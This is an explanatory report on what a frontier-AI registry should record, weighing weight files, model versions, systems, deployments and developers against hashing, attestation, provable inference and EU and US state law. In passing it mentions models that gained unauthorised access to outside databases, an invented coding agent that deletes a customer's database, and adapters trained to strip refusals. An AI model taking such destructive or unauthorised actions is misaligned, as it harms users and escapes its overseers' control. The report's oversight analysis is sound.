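# Choosing the Unit of Registration for Frontier AI: Weights, Systems, Deployments or Developers

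## What a registry of frontier AI records, and the units it could use

A registry of frontier AI is an official record in which companies must enter themselves, their most capable AI models, or the products they build on those models. "Frontier" means the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. China already registers algorithms and chatbots. New York opened a registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A bill in Congress would create a federal equivalent.

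Anyone who designs such a registry has to decide what one entry describes: a set of files, a model, a finished product, one organisation's use of that product, or the company behind all of them. This choice determines what an official can later look up, compare or shut down, but it is easy to overlook because people call nearly all of these "the model".

### How registration differs from licensing, standards and disclosure

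*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes registration as a condition of taking part legally in a jurisdiction, which requires that a government agency know about the person, company, property or type of good in question. American law requires registration for cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings, among many other things. The process is similar across fields. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains that the registrant files information, often pays a fee, updates the filing after material changes, and faces fines or other penalties for failing to file.

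A licence goes further than registration because the authority assesses the applicant before granting approval. This requires a capable agency and criteria for its decisions. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), estimates that setting these up would take months, if not years. A safety standard governs how a product must behave or how a company must work, and it can bind people who are not on any register. Public disclosure informs the public, whereas registration mainly informs the government.

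In practice these categories overlap. Some registers publish what they receive, and Guha and colleagues point out that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing. One usable test is to count a scheme as a licence, whatever it is called, if the authority can reject a complete and truthful filing.

### The case for registering models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was an early and much-cited proposal, published in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It argued that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to tell them, and that each company could only guess at what its rivals were building. It proposed that governments register large models, with the threshold near and slightly above GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities,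 but would not hand over the model or the data files. A developer could lose its registration for an inadequate or deceptive filing, and it would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to buy its services.

Hadfield's 2026 restatement keeps this design and specifies what a developer would file. The developer would report the computing power and quantity of data used in training, the number of parameters (the trained numbers inside the model), and the nature and sources of the data. It would also report which tests it had run on the model's behaviour and safety, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. No test would be compulsory, but a developer that had run no safety tests would have to say so.

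The filings would go only to the government. In 2023 the authors said this was to protect trade secrets, and contrasted their scheme with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield compares the arrangement to tax, where officials see commercial details without this implying that the public should see them too. Rivals, academics and journalists could not catch errors in the filings because they could not read them, so the registry's own staff would have to do the checking.

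Hadfield calls the aim legibility, a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott. Early states mapped plots of land and imposed surnames so they could tell whom to tax. She argues that large language models are hard for a modern state to see, partly because they are general-purpose, so rules for particular uses miss the underlying technology. Nobody can yet explain well how they work or predict what they will do at larger scale. Companies also build the best ones under trade secrecy, so a researcher cannot buy one and take it apart like a car. On this view, the registration threshold marks where the government's knowledge runs out, without implying that danger begins there.

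Registration should come before substantive rules because a legislature that writes the safety rules first is guessing about a technology that only the companies can examine. Toner and Fist favoured the same order in their summary of workshops that two Washington think tanks held in 2023. They judged better government visibility ready to implement, but thought compulsory evaluations and security rules were less ready because best practice was immature and agencies lacked capacity.

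The argument was easier to make in 2023 than it is now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, still favours generating evidence to inform later policy. But it also reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were once hypothetical. A government no longer needs a register to learn that such problems exist, though it may well need one to learn which models have them and who is running those models. For that purpose, the contents of an entry matter a good deal.

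The 2023 design has a gap here because nearly everything on Hadfield's list describes a trained network, and no item covers the instructions, tools and filters that a company adds to the network before anyone uses it. Guha and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a model below a capability threshold when officials first look at it may pass the threshold later, since further training, better prompting or added software can raise its capabilities after release.

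### The units, from weight files up to the company

An invented example helps distinguish the candidate units. The developer Larkfield trains a base model, Wren, using 2×10^26 arithmetic operations. Over a year it releases three versions of Wren, in March, July and November, and serves each in two number formats. It runs four products: a chat assistant, a coding agent, a customer-service agent, and a programming interface through which other firms' software can call Wren. Larkfield changes these products' prompts and filters every month. It has 5,000 business customers, and people and programs open 40 million sessions a day.

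The weights are at the bottom of the stack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A weight artifact is a particular set of files holding a model's weights in one number format. Larkfield might store the July version in a 16-bit format and also as a copy rounded to 8 bits, which takes half the memory and is cheaper to run. The two sets of files are entirely different byte by byte, though the models they hold behave almost alike.

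A model version is the model after a given round of training, usually released under a name or date. Wren has three. A model line is all the versions that descend from one large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the three Wrens form one line. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar unit, in a registry that would group models into families and require developers to keep details current only for the most capable model on each measurable dimension. A derivative is a model made by further training, merging or converting an existing one. If an insurer trains the July version further on its own claims files, the result is a derivative of Wren, and it is not obvious whether that derivative belongs in Larkfield's entry, the insurer's, or neither.

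A system is one or more models together with prompts, tools, scaffolding, routing and filters. Prompts here are standing instructions that the company places ahead of whatever the user types. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and scaffolding is software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Routing software picks which model answers a request, and filters block some inputs and outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think these additions matter more and more because powerful systems now combine several models and get some of their capabilities from scaffolding and from the computing power used while they run. They ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train. A register of models would at most list the parts of such a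 system, without recording how they are combined.

A deployment is a system made available for a stated use by a stated organisation, including use inside the developer. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system for users. Larkfield is the deployer of its own chat assistant, but if a bank offers the customer-service agent to its account holders, the bank is the deployer of that agent. New York's statute uses "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a model available to third parties, and deals with internal use separately. An instance is one running session of a system, with its own user and history. Larkfield has 40 million instances a day. The developer is the organisation that trains the model.

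Legal definitions do not follow these distinctions. Hadfield defines a model as a large neural network that performs mathematical operations on an input to produce an output. New York's statute defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could also include the prompts and filters. Two officials using these definitions could register different things as "the model".

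### Trigger, unit and filer are separate choices

A registration law has to specify what triggers the duty to register, what each entry describes and who must file it. People debating AI registries often confuse these questions, usually by assuming that a threshold defined for models requires a register of models.

Triggers come in several kinds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists technical inputs, capability metrics and deployment context among the possible elements of a definition. Legislators have mostly chosen a technical input, training compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York use the same compute threshold, which New York's text puts at more than 10^26 operations. Both states count the original training run and the developer's later modifications. Larkfield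 is well above that threshold, and because the original run's compute counts toward every version of Wren, each version is a frontier model in its own right.

Training compute is harder to count when a model is close to the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and whether a run that failed and restarted from a checkpoint counts twice. They also doubt that the total tracks what matters. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. They suggest instead triggering the duty by a property of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion in a calendar year on the relevant research and development. A legislature could adopt that trigger and still require a separate entry for every model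 version.

The reverse combination is the one enacted into law. New York's filing duty falls on companies that have trained a model above the compute line and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, but the details the statute lists for the filing are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows the same pattern with different financial tests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office accurately describes the result as a public registry of filed developers.

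| Scheme | What triggers the duty | What one entry describes | Who files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues | A model's size and capabilities | A model | The developer |
| US medical-device registration | Making, distributing or importing devices | An establishment, and each device it markets | The establishment |
| New York's RAISE Act | A model's training compute, plus company revenue | A company | The company |
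| FRONTIER Act bill | A model's training compute, plus company revenue and AI spending | A company | The company |

Both American texts require a new statement when a frontier model changes owners. Larkfield would have to refile if it sold Wren, although the listed details do not include the model's name. New York also requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, but on their own websites. Hadfield's observation that the United States had no AI-specific registration regime is now out of date, but the registry that has opened still does not collect most of the information she wanted.

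The choice of filer matters most where the developer and the deployer are different organisations. Larkfield knows what data went into Wren, while the bank knows what it lets the customer-service agent do with people's accounts. If the law requires only one of them to file, the regulator will get good answers only to the questions that organisation can answer. Of the three choices, the trigger can probably be the least precise, since a crude threshold is good enough if it covers the right dozen companies, whereas every later check depends on the unit.

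### Three tests for any unit

An auditor compares a registry entry with the thing it describes, so that thing must be identifiable and stay unchanged long enough for the comparison. Hadfield notes that an outsider who sends test prompts to a proprietary model cannot verify which filters shaped the answers, and can hardly tell which specific model received a given prompt or whether the developer changed the model afterwards. If the registry lists companies, an auditor can confirm Larkfield's address and owners. Checking whether the coding agent's current filters match those on file, as a registry of systems would allow, requires access inside Larkfield.

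An incident investigation works in the other direction, from an event to a registry entry. Suppose that on 9 August the coding agent deletes a customer's database. The investigator has to work out whether the session used the March or the July version, which of two formats it was in, and which prompts and filters were in place that month. A unit of registration suits this purpose if its entry narrows the search to something whose behaviour an expert can reproduce.

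An enforcement order to correct, suspend or withdraw something has to name it precisely enough for the company to obey and for a court to tell whether it did. Hadfield suggests that suspending a registration could act as an off-switch, rapidly halting a model's deployment, and how much is halted depends on the unit. If one entry covers the whole Wren line, a suspension stops all three versions, along with four products and service to 5,000 business customers. If one entry covers a single weight artifact, Larkfield can comply by moving its traffic to the copy in the other number format, and the behaviour that worried the regulator continues.

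## Registering weight artifacts

Weight files are the easiest of these units to identify exactly. A computer can reduce a file to a short code, called a hash, that changes if any bit of the file changes, and two people can compare hashes without showing each other the files. A register of weight artifacts would consist mostly of these hashes. Software companies already sign models this way, so making an entry is fairly routine, but it is harder to check whether a running model matches its entry.

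### From a folder of files to a signed entry

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, issued a standard for signing models in June 2025. The standard treats a model as a bundle of related files and uses a single signature to cover them all (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

Suppose Larkfield wants to register the 16-bit copy of its July version of Wren, which has 400 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 800 gigabytes, which Larkfield stores as 160 files of 5 gigabytes each.

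Larkfield has to decide which other files belong in the bundle. The configuration file gives the number and width of the network's layers, and nobody can run the weights without it. The tokenizer turns text into the numbered word-pieces that the network takes as input, so swapping it would change the model's output without changing any weights. The standard can cover both files and training datasets, but the signer chooses what to include. A registry would need to set the list of files itself, or two developers' entries would cover different things.

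The signing software then runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reads the whole file and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. It lists each file's name and hash in a manifest, and computes one overall hash from the listed hashes. Larkfield signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that Larkfield signed this exact list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes an envelope that holds the manifest and its signature, and an outer bundle that holds the envelope. The bundle is one small file, separate from the model.

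Larkfield would lodge this small file, along with the version name, number format and date. The 800 gigabytes of weights would stay where they are, which meets Hadfield's condition that developers should not have to hand over the model. A developer can sign through Sigstore, a public service that records signatures in an open log, or with its own private certificates if it does not want to reveal an unreleased model.

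The signature shows who filed the list and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the files contain the model that evaluators tested, because Larkfield could also hash and sign a folder of random numbers. An auditor can rely on the entry only if whoever evaluated the July version hashed the files they tested and put the same hash in their report.

### Three ways to check a running model

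In the simplest check, an inspector goes to the machines that serve the model, hashes the files there and compares the results with the manifest. No existing model is too large for this. A current processor core computes SHA-256 at very roughly one to two gigabytes a second, so one core could hash 800 gigabytes in around ten minutes if the disks could supply data that fast, and the files could be split among many cores.

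The inspector, however, reads a disk at only one moment. Larkfield chooses which machines to show, may serve Wren from thousands of them, and could load different weights an hour later. Serving software can also convert weights to a smaller format while loading them, so that the numbers in the chip's memory don't match the entry even though the files on the disk do.

Hardware attestation deals with some of this. Certain processors and AI chips can run software in a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware measures the software as it starts and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built in. The report covers the weights only if the measured software hashes the weight files as it loads them and adds the hash to the report. A registry official can then remotely compare that hash with the registry entry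 as often as necessary.

Confidential computing no longer has to slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with the protection on and off on one machine with NVIDIA B200 chips. Throughput fell by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with unmodified standard software. Both authors work for a company in the confidential-computing business, so the lower figure is probably the best case. Memory capacity did not change, and the protection sets no fixed limit on model size, but part of the slowdown grows with the encrypted traffic between chips, so it matters more for a model spread over many chips.

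Attestation's weak point is that it requires trust in the chip maker. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that it relies on the vendor's root keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from its timing or power use. It also works only on chips built for it, and Song excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium from these. Making attestation compulsory for registration would in effect limit which hardware some developers could buy.

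The remaining method uses mathematics in place of trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a piece of data computed from the weights that ties the provider to them much as a hash would. It can then attach to a reply a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced it, and a checker needs neither the weights nor a special chip. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute, once per model, and then serves for roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

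Progress here has been quick. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM, an older system, and with two others from November 2026, Song's and the one *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes.

| System | Largest model proved | Proving time | What one proof covers | Keeps the weights secret |
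|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | An approximate version of the model | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 110 tokens a second | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stopped | No |
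| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion, with parts of the method tried on larger models | 450 seconds for one proof | A random sample of the computation, in the number formats actually served | By design |

All of this takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much work per chip as normal serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable's factor is about 90 against a standard 8-bit engine. Its headline figure of 41 to 50 is lower because the baseline is Solberg's own slower serving software. Sampling reduces the work of proving but leaves most of the computation unchecked. In a September 2026 experiment on the small model TinyLlama, *Seal, Then Sample* found that proving seven of 47 chunks of a computation took 22% of the time needed for all of them. Song's default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the work on every reply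 and still pass.

Larkfield could not prove 40 million sessions a day on these terms. It could answer spot checks, since at FlashProve's speed a single H100 chip could prove about 9,000 requests of 1,024 tokens a day. A regulator could pick a few thousand replies at random after Larkfield had sent them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests a similar use, verifying that companies comply with requirements to pace AI development. However, spot checks cover only replies that somebody asks about, so they would miss an unregistered model that runs inside the company and answers nobody outside.

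A more basic problem is that FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers throughout, which does not always agree with the original. They do this because a full proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Ordinary AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with the number of requests a server handles together. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve the figures were 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text. A company that serves the ordinary model will therefore sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply. It can serve the whole-number version instead, which loses some accuracy, or the regulator can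 accept a looser test.

A registry would also have to link the SHA-256 hashes in a signed manifest to the commitment that a proof refers to, because nobody can compute one from the other. With open weights this is easy, because anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files. With closed weights, someone has to watch the developer compute the commitment from the registered files, including the conversion to whole numbers, and the entry should include both the hashes and the commitment.

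### What a match establishes

A hash that matches a registry entry shows that the files are identical, bit for bit, to the registered ones. Within the limits just described, an attestation shows that a particular machine loaded those files, and a proof shows that those weights produced a particular reply. None of these shows that the product behaves as it did in testing.

Song lists ways a provider could quietly give customers less than it advertised. A hash of the loaded weights would expose a smaller model or a coarser number format, but not a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take into account), cheaper hidden instructions, a lower limit on how long the model reasons, or a stored answer to somebody else's similar question. In those last four cases, the weights are exactly as registered. FlashProve-Next is designed to commit the hidden prompts and sampling rule along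 with the weights, which makes it a check on part of a system rather than on a weight artifact.

If an inspector hashes the weights of the coding agent that deleted a customer's database on 9 August and finds that they match the July entry, that rules out a change to the weights since July and gives an expert the right network to experiment on. It does not show that the agent was safe. The cause may still have been a prompt that Larkfield rewrote on 6 August, a filter it removed, or a new tool that let the agent run commands without asking.

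A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. If Larkfield repacks the same weights into 80 files instead of 160, the manifest changes completely. Larkfield can also reorder the units within a layer and adjust the connections to match, which changes the files' hashes but not the function the network computes. A mismatch may therefore mean a different model or the same model stored differently, and the hashes can't show which, because hash functions are designed to give unrelated results for similar files.

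### Number formats and adapters

The most common innocent reason for a mismatch is a change of number format. Suppose one weight in the 16-bit copy of Wren has the value 0.73828125, which the bfloat16 format stores as two bytes, 3F 3D in hexadecimal. Larkfield then converts the model to 8 bits with a simple method that rounds each weight in a group to the nearest multiple of 0.01. This weight is 73.8 steps of 0.01, which rounds to 74, so the new file stores it as the single byte 4A and stores the step size once for the whole group. When the model runs, it uses 0.74 for this weight.

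The same thing happens to the other 400 billion numbers. The files shrink from 800 to about 400 gigabytes, and no hash on the old manifest matches any weight file in the new folder. An inspector cannot undo the conversion, because the next value up in the 16-bit format, 0.7421875, also rounds to 74. Customers don't notice the conversion and keep using a product called Wren. But a converted model can behave differently from the original that an auditor examined. In Solberg's tests, the most likely next token differed between an 8-bit version of Qwen3-32B and the 16-bit version at about one position in twenty.

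Adapters cause the same problem in another way. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers trained to specialise a model while the original weights stay fixed. In the usual form, the model's weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. But the product BA is as large as W, so merging the adapter into the model changes nearly all of the 67 million numbers, which changes the hash. The register shows only a new hash, whether the adapter was trained to adjust a customer-service agent's tone slightly or to remove the model's refusals.

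Larkfield could instead keep the adapter in its own file and apply it when the model runs. The original files would still match their entry, so an inspector who hashed only those would pass a model with changed behaviour. The check therefore has to cover everything the machine loads. IBM's instructions for verifying its signed models similarly require the user to first make sure that no files in the folder have been added, removed or modified.

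A registry could require an entry for every conversion and every merged adapter. NVIDIA already signs each version of the models it hosts in its catalogue, so making the entries is manageable. For Larkfield, three versions in two formats make six entries. If 500 of its 5,000 business customers each trained an adapter and had it merged into one of the copies, the register would hold 506 entries, and the official reading it would not be able to tell which ones mattered.

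It would probably be better for the developer to submit the conversion recipe, meaning the program, its settings and any sample data it used. If the program always gives the same output from the same input, an inspector can run it on the registered 16-bit files and check whether the hash of the result matches that of the 8-bit copy in service. Solberg uses such a program to derive Sable's whole-number models. The recipe shows where a set of files came from, but it does not settle whether the law should treat the result as a new model, which is a question about versions.

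### Testing commercial services from the outside

Most people who use a model cannot hash its weights, because the provider sends them only text. Researchers have therefore tried to tell from the text alone whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on model substitution, counts smaller models, unrelated models, fine-tuned variants and versions of the advertised model in a coarser number format as substitutes. By that definition, Larkfield would be substituting whenever it moved customers from the advertised 16-bit copy to the 8-bit one.

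An early field study, *Model Equality Testing* by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), used a statistical test to compare commercial services' replies with those of reference copies of four Llama models, given the same prompts. The reference copies used the weights Meta had released. In the summer of 2024, replies from 11 of 31 services differed in distribution from the reference. These differences could have come from number formats, fine-tuning or other serving choices, so they do not establish fraud. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried a different test on three commercial services and cited earlier work showing that a provider can evade detection by substituting another model only at random or by recognising benchmark questions.

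Honest providers serve the same model in different ways, which makes all these tests harder. They choose how much randomness to allow, penalise repetition, and add default instructions, mostly without saying so. To account for this, *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model. The test relies on an honest provider's settings shifting the whole batch of replies together, whereas partial substitution affects only some of them. The study collected 143,955 replies from 26 honest services, each running one of two open models, and from six substitute models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest service. When a provider swapped in another model for 10% of replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

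That is impressive for a method that uses only text, but it would be weak grounds for a penalty. If a regulator tested 1,000 services, 50 of which substituted a tenth of their replies, the test would catch about 35 of those 50 at the rates above and might wrongly flag as many as 66 honest services. A regulator could reasonably use such a test to decide where to send an inspector with the manifest.

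The newer studies also measure how well the tests work, but they don't establish how common substitution is today. The 2024 count is old and covered only open models, for which the researchers could run their own reference copy. For closed models, the usual reference is the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, an October 2026 study of resellers, collected most of its reference replies this way. This comparison can catch a reseller that passes off a cheap model as Wren, but not Larkfield serving something other than the Wren it registered, because both sets of replies would come from Larkfield. To detect that, an auditor needs replies from a copy that runs on the registered files, so the test still depends on hashes and access.

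### Open weights

Anyone can download open weights and check them as the inspector would. If Larkfield published the July version with its signed manifest, a hospital that found a copy on an unfamiliar website could hash it and know within minutes whether it was genuine. A hosting site could hash every upload and automatically label identical copies, whatever their names. A weight-level register works best in this case, and the check needs no cooperation from whoever holds the copy.

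Exact matching cannot identify altered copies of registered weights, because changing a single bit breaks the match. After a popular release, people convert the weights to other formats, merge in adapters, train them further and combine them with other models. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could make a change that breaks the match in seconds, without noticeably affecting the model.

A registry that kept the original files of open models, as well as their hashes, could identify some altered copies. If every weight in a suspect copy were within one rounding step of the original, that would be strong evidence of a plain format conversion. Extensive further training makes this comparison less conclusive, and reordering the model's internal units defeats a simple weight-by-weight check. Fingerprinting methods look for output patterns that survive such changes, but they give only a probability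 that two models are related, whereas a hash match is definite. Even after identifying copies, the registry would have no way to recall them.

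## Model versions: when a changed model needs a new entry

Developers keep changing a model after they have named it, so a registry of models needs a rule for when a change requires a new entry. The name is a poor guide because it can cover many models. McKernon and colleagues point out that GPT-3, as OpenAI first published it, was a family of eight models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, and that by 2024 at least fifty models could be classed as GPT-3. Hashes are no better, because even changing the number format alters them completely. Existing rules use other tests, which give different answers for the same change.

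### The EU rule for a provider's own changes

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission distinguishes one model from another. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

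Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. It remains the same model whatever the provider or its contractors do to it after that, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because providers keep distilling, converting and merging their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. All three versions of Wren, in both number formats, are therefore one model. Suppose Larkfield spent 1×10^25 operations on further training for the July version and 8×10^25 for the November version. The November version would still be the same model, even though its further training used 40% as many operations as the original run.

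In return, the provider has to keep its technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models, the provider must also assess that risk continuously. An EU file on Wren would therefore describe the whole model line as it currently stands. That makes incidents harder to trace. Someone investigating the database deletion of 9 August would need the July text, and keeping the document current does not by itself preserve it.

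The EU's closest equivalent to registration of frontier models is a duty to notify the Commission. It applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the Act presumes to have systemic risk. The provider must notify within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. Larkfield planned a run twenty times the threshold, so it would have had to notify the Commission before Wren existed. In its filing, Larkfield would state the compute to two significant figures, 2.0×10^26, and explain how it made the estimate.

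Larkfield could argue in the same filing that Wren exceptionally poses no systemic risk, though the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. If the Commission agreed, Larkfield would have to notify again after any substantial change in the facts behind that decision. Otherwise the July and November versions appear to need no notification of their own. If a model starts below the threshold, however, its provider must keep counting operations across versions. If the original run took 9×10^24 operations and a later version adds 2×10^24, the total reaches 1.1×10^25 and the provider has to notify for the first time. The Commission therefore learns early that a large model is coming, but it can't tell from notifications alone which version is in service.

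### When another company makes the change

A company that modifies another provider's model, and is not working on that provider's behalf, becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Wren, a third is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP.

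An outside company that licensed Wren's weights and added 8×10^25 FLOP of training would cross that line. If it offered the result in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk, although its documentation would only need to cover the modification. The Commission reasons that Larkfield could not have foreseen how so much extra training would change the risks. Yet Larkfield used the same amount of compute on its own November version without creating a new model. The rule sensibly settles who is responsible for a modified model, but it doesn't measure how far the model has changed.

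A third of the original compute is also a very high threshold. The guidelines approximate the training compute of a standard dense language model as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If Wren is such a model, with 400 billion parameters, then 2×10^26 operations correspond to about 83 trillion tokens, and a third of that is about 28 trillion. An insurer that trained Wren further on a billion tokens of claims files would use about 2.4×10^21 operations, roughly 1/28,000 of the compute that would make it a provider.

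The European Commission intended this result, explaining in its published Q&A that it wanted most fine-tuning to create no new obligations. The insurer's derivative therefore needs no separate EU filing. If the insurer trained it through Larkfield's API and Larkfield kept control of the weights, the Commission might treat Larkfield as the modifier. The derivative would then fall within Wren's lifecycle.

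Compute measures how much work went into a modification, but a little work can change a model a lot. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a commentary from the law firm DLA Piper, reports cases in which institutions quickly changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, using far less compute than the one-third threshold. The underlying test of significant change could still cover such cases, but a company that checks only the compute threshold would miss them.

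The one-third cutoff is also inexact, because the guidelines allow compute estimates a 30% margin of error. Wren's reported 2.0×10^26 could be between 1.4 and 2.6×10^26, which puts a third of it between 4.7 and 8.7×10^25. The outside company's 8×10^25 falls inside that range. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3×10^24. A company that adds 5×10^25 to Wren is therefore under the cutoff if Larkfield has disclosed its figure, but at fifteen times the cutoff if Larkfield has kept it secret. A registry could fix this by letting modifiers look up the original compute, but not under the confidential design that Hadfield prefers.

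### Chains of modifiers

Suppose that three companies modify Wren in turn, each starting from the previous company's weights and adding 5×10^25. Together they add 1.5×10^26, or 75% of the original compute. If they know Wren's original compute, the amount each adds is under 6.7×10^25, so none becomes a provider by the indicative test. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications.

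They also leave unclear whether the "original model" for the second company is Wren or the version it received. If it is the version received, the threshold rises with every modification. Each company could add just under a third of all the compute used so far, and after three modifications the total could reach almost (4/3)^3, or 2.37, times the original compute without anyone crossing the threshold. The Commission could still decide that one of the changes was significant, but it would first have to learn about a model that nobody had notified it of.

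A registry could close this gap by counting compute from the last ancestor that has a full entry. The second company in the chain would then reach 1×10^26, cross the threshold and file a full entry, and the count would start again from its model. The second company has to know what the first one did, so every derivative would need to come with a short statement of its parent and the compute added.

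### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California and New York both require a frontier developer to publish a report on its website no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Neither state registers individual models. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has applied since January 2026, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

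New York's definitions do not cover "substantially modified". Both states require each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a report. Larkfield might report whenever further training exceeds 10% of the original compute, while a competitor might have an internal committee decide case by case. Each company must follow its own framework and, if it materially changes the framework, publish a justification within 30 days. An official can therefore hold Larkfield to its own test, but cannot assume that two companies' reports reflect changes of similar size. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line must also report, but they need not write a framework, so they may have no published test.

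This approach is defensible as a rule for disclosure. The developer knows better than a legislature which changes matter, and a number fixed in a statute would soon be out of date. Anthropic's own proposal for transparency legislation uses the same trigger, requiring developers to update their published documents when they substantially modify a model. But officials want to compare registry entries from different companies, and for that they would need at least a common minimum standard for when a changed model needs a new entry.

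New York also treats outside modifiers differently from the EU. If an outside company modifies Wren using 8×10^25 operations, the result is a frontier model there, at 2.8×10^26, because the original run counts toward the model's total. However, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold, and the outside company has used 8×10^25. One could argue that the original run should count toward the company's total too, since it counts toward the model's, but the company did not carry out that run. On the more natural reading, it is not a frontier developer and owes no report. Larkfield doesn't seem to owe one either, since it neither made nor deployed the modified version.

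Whether New York or the EU is stricter depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. New York's threshold for a modifier is fixed at 10^26 operations, while the EU's rises with the original compute and passes 10^26 once the original exceeds 3×10^26. A company that adds 1.5×10^26 to a model trained with 9×10^26 becomes a frontier developer in New York but stays under the EU's threshold of 3×10^26.

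### Grouping versions into families

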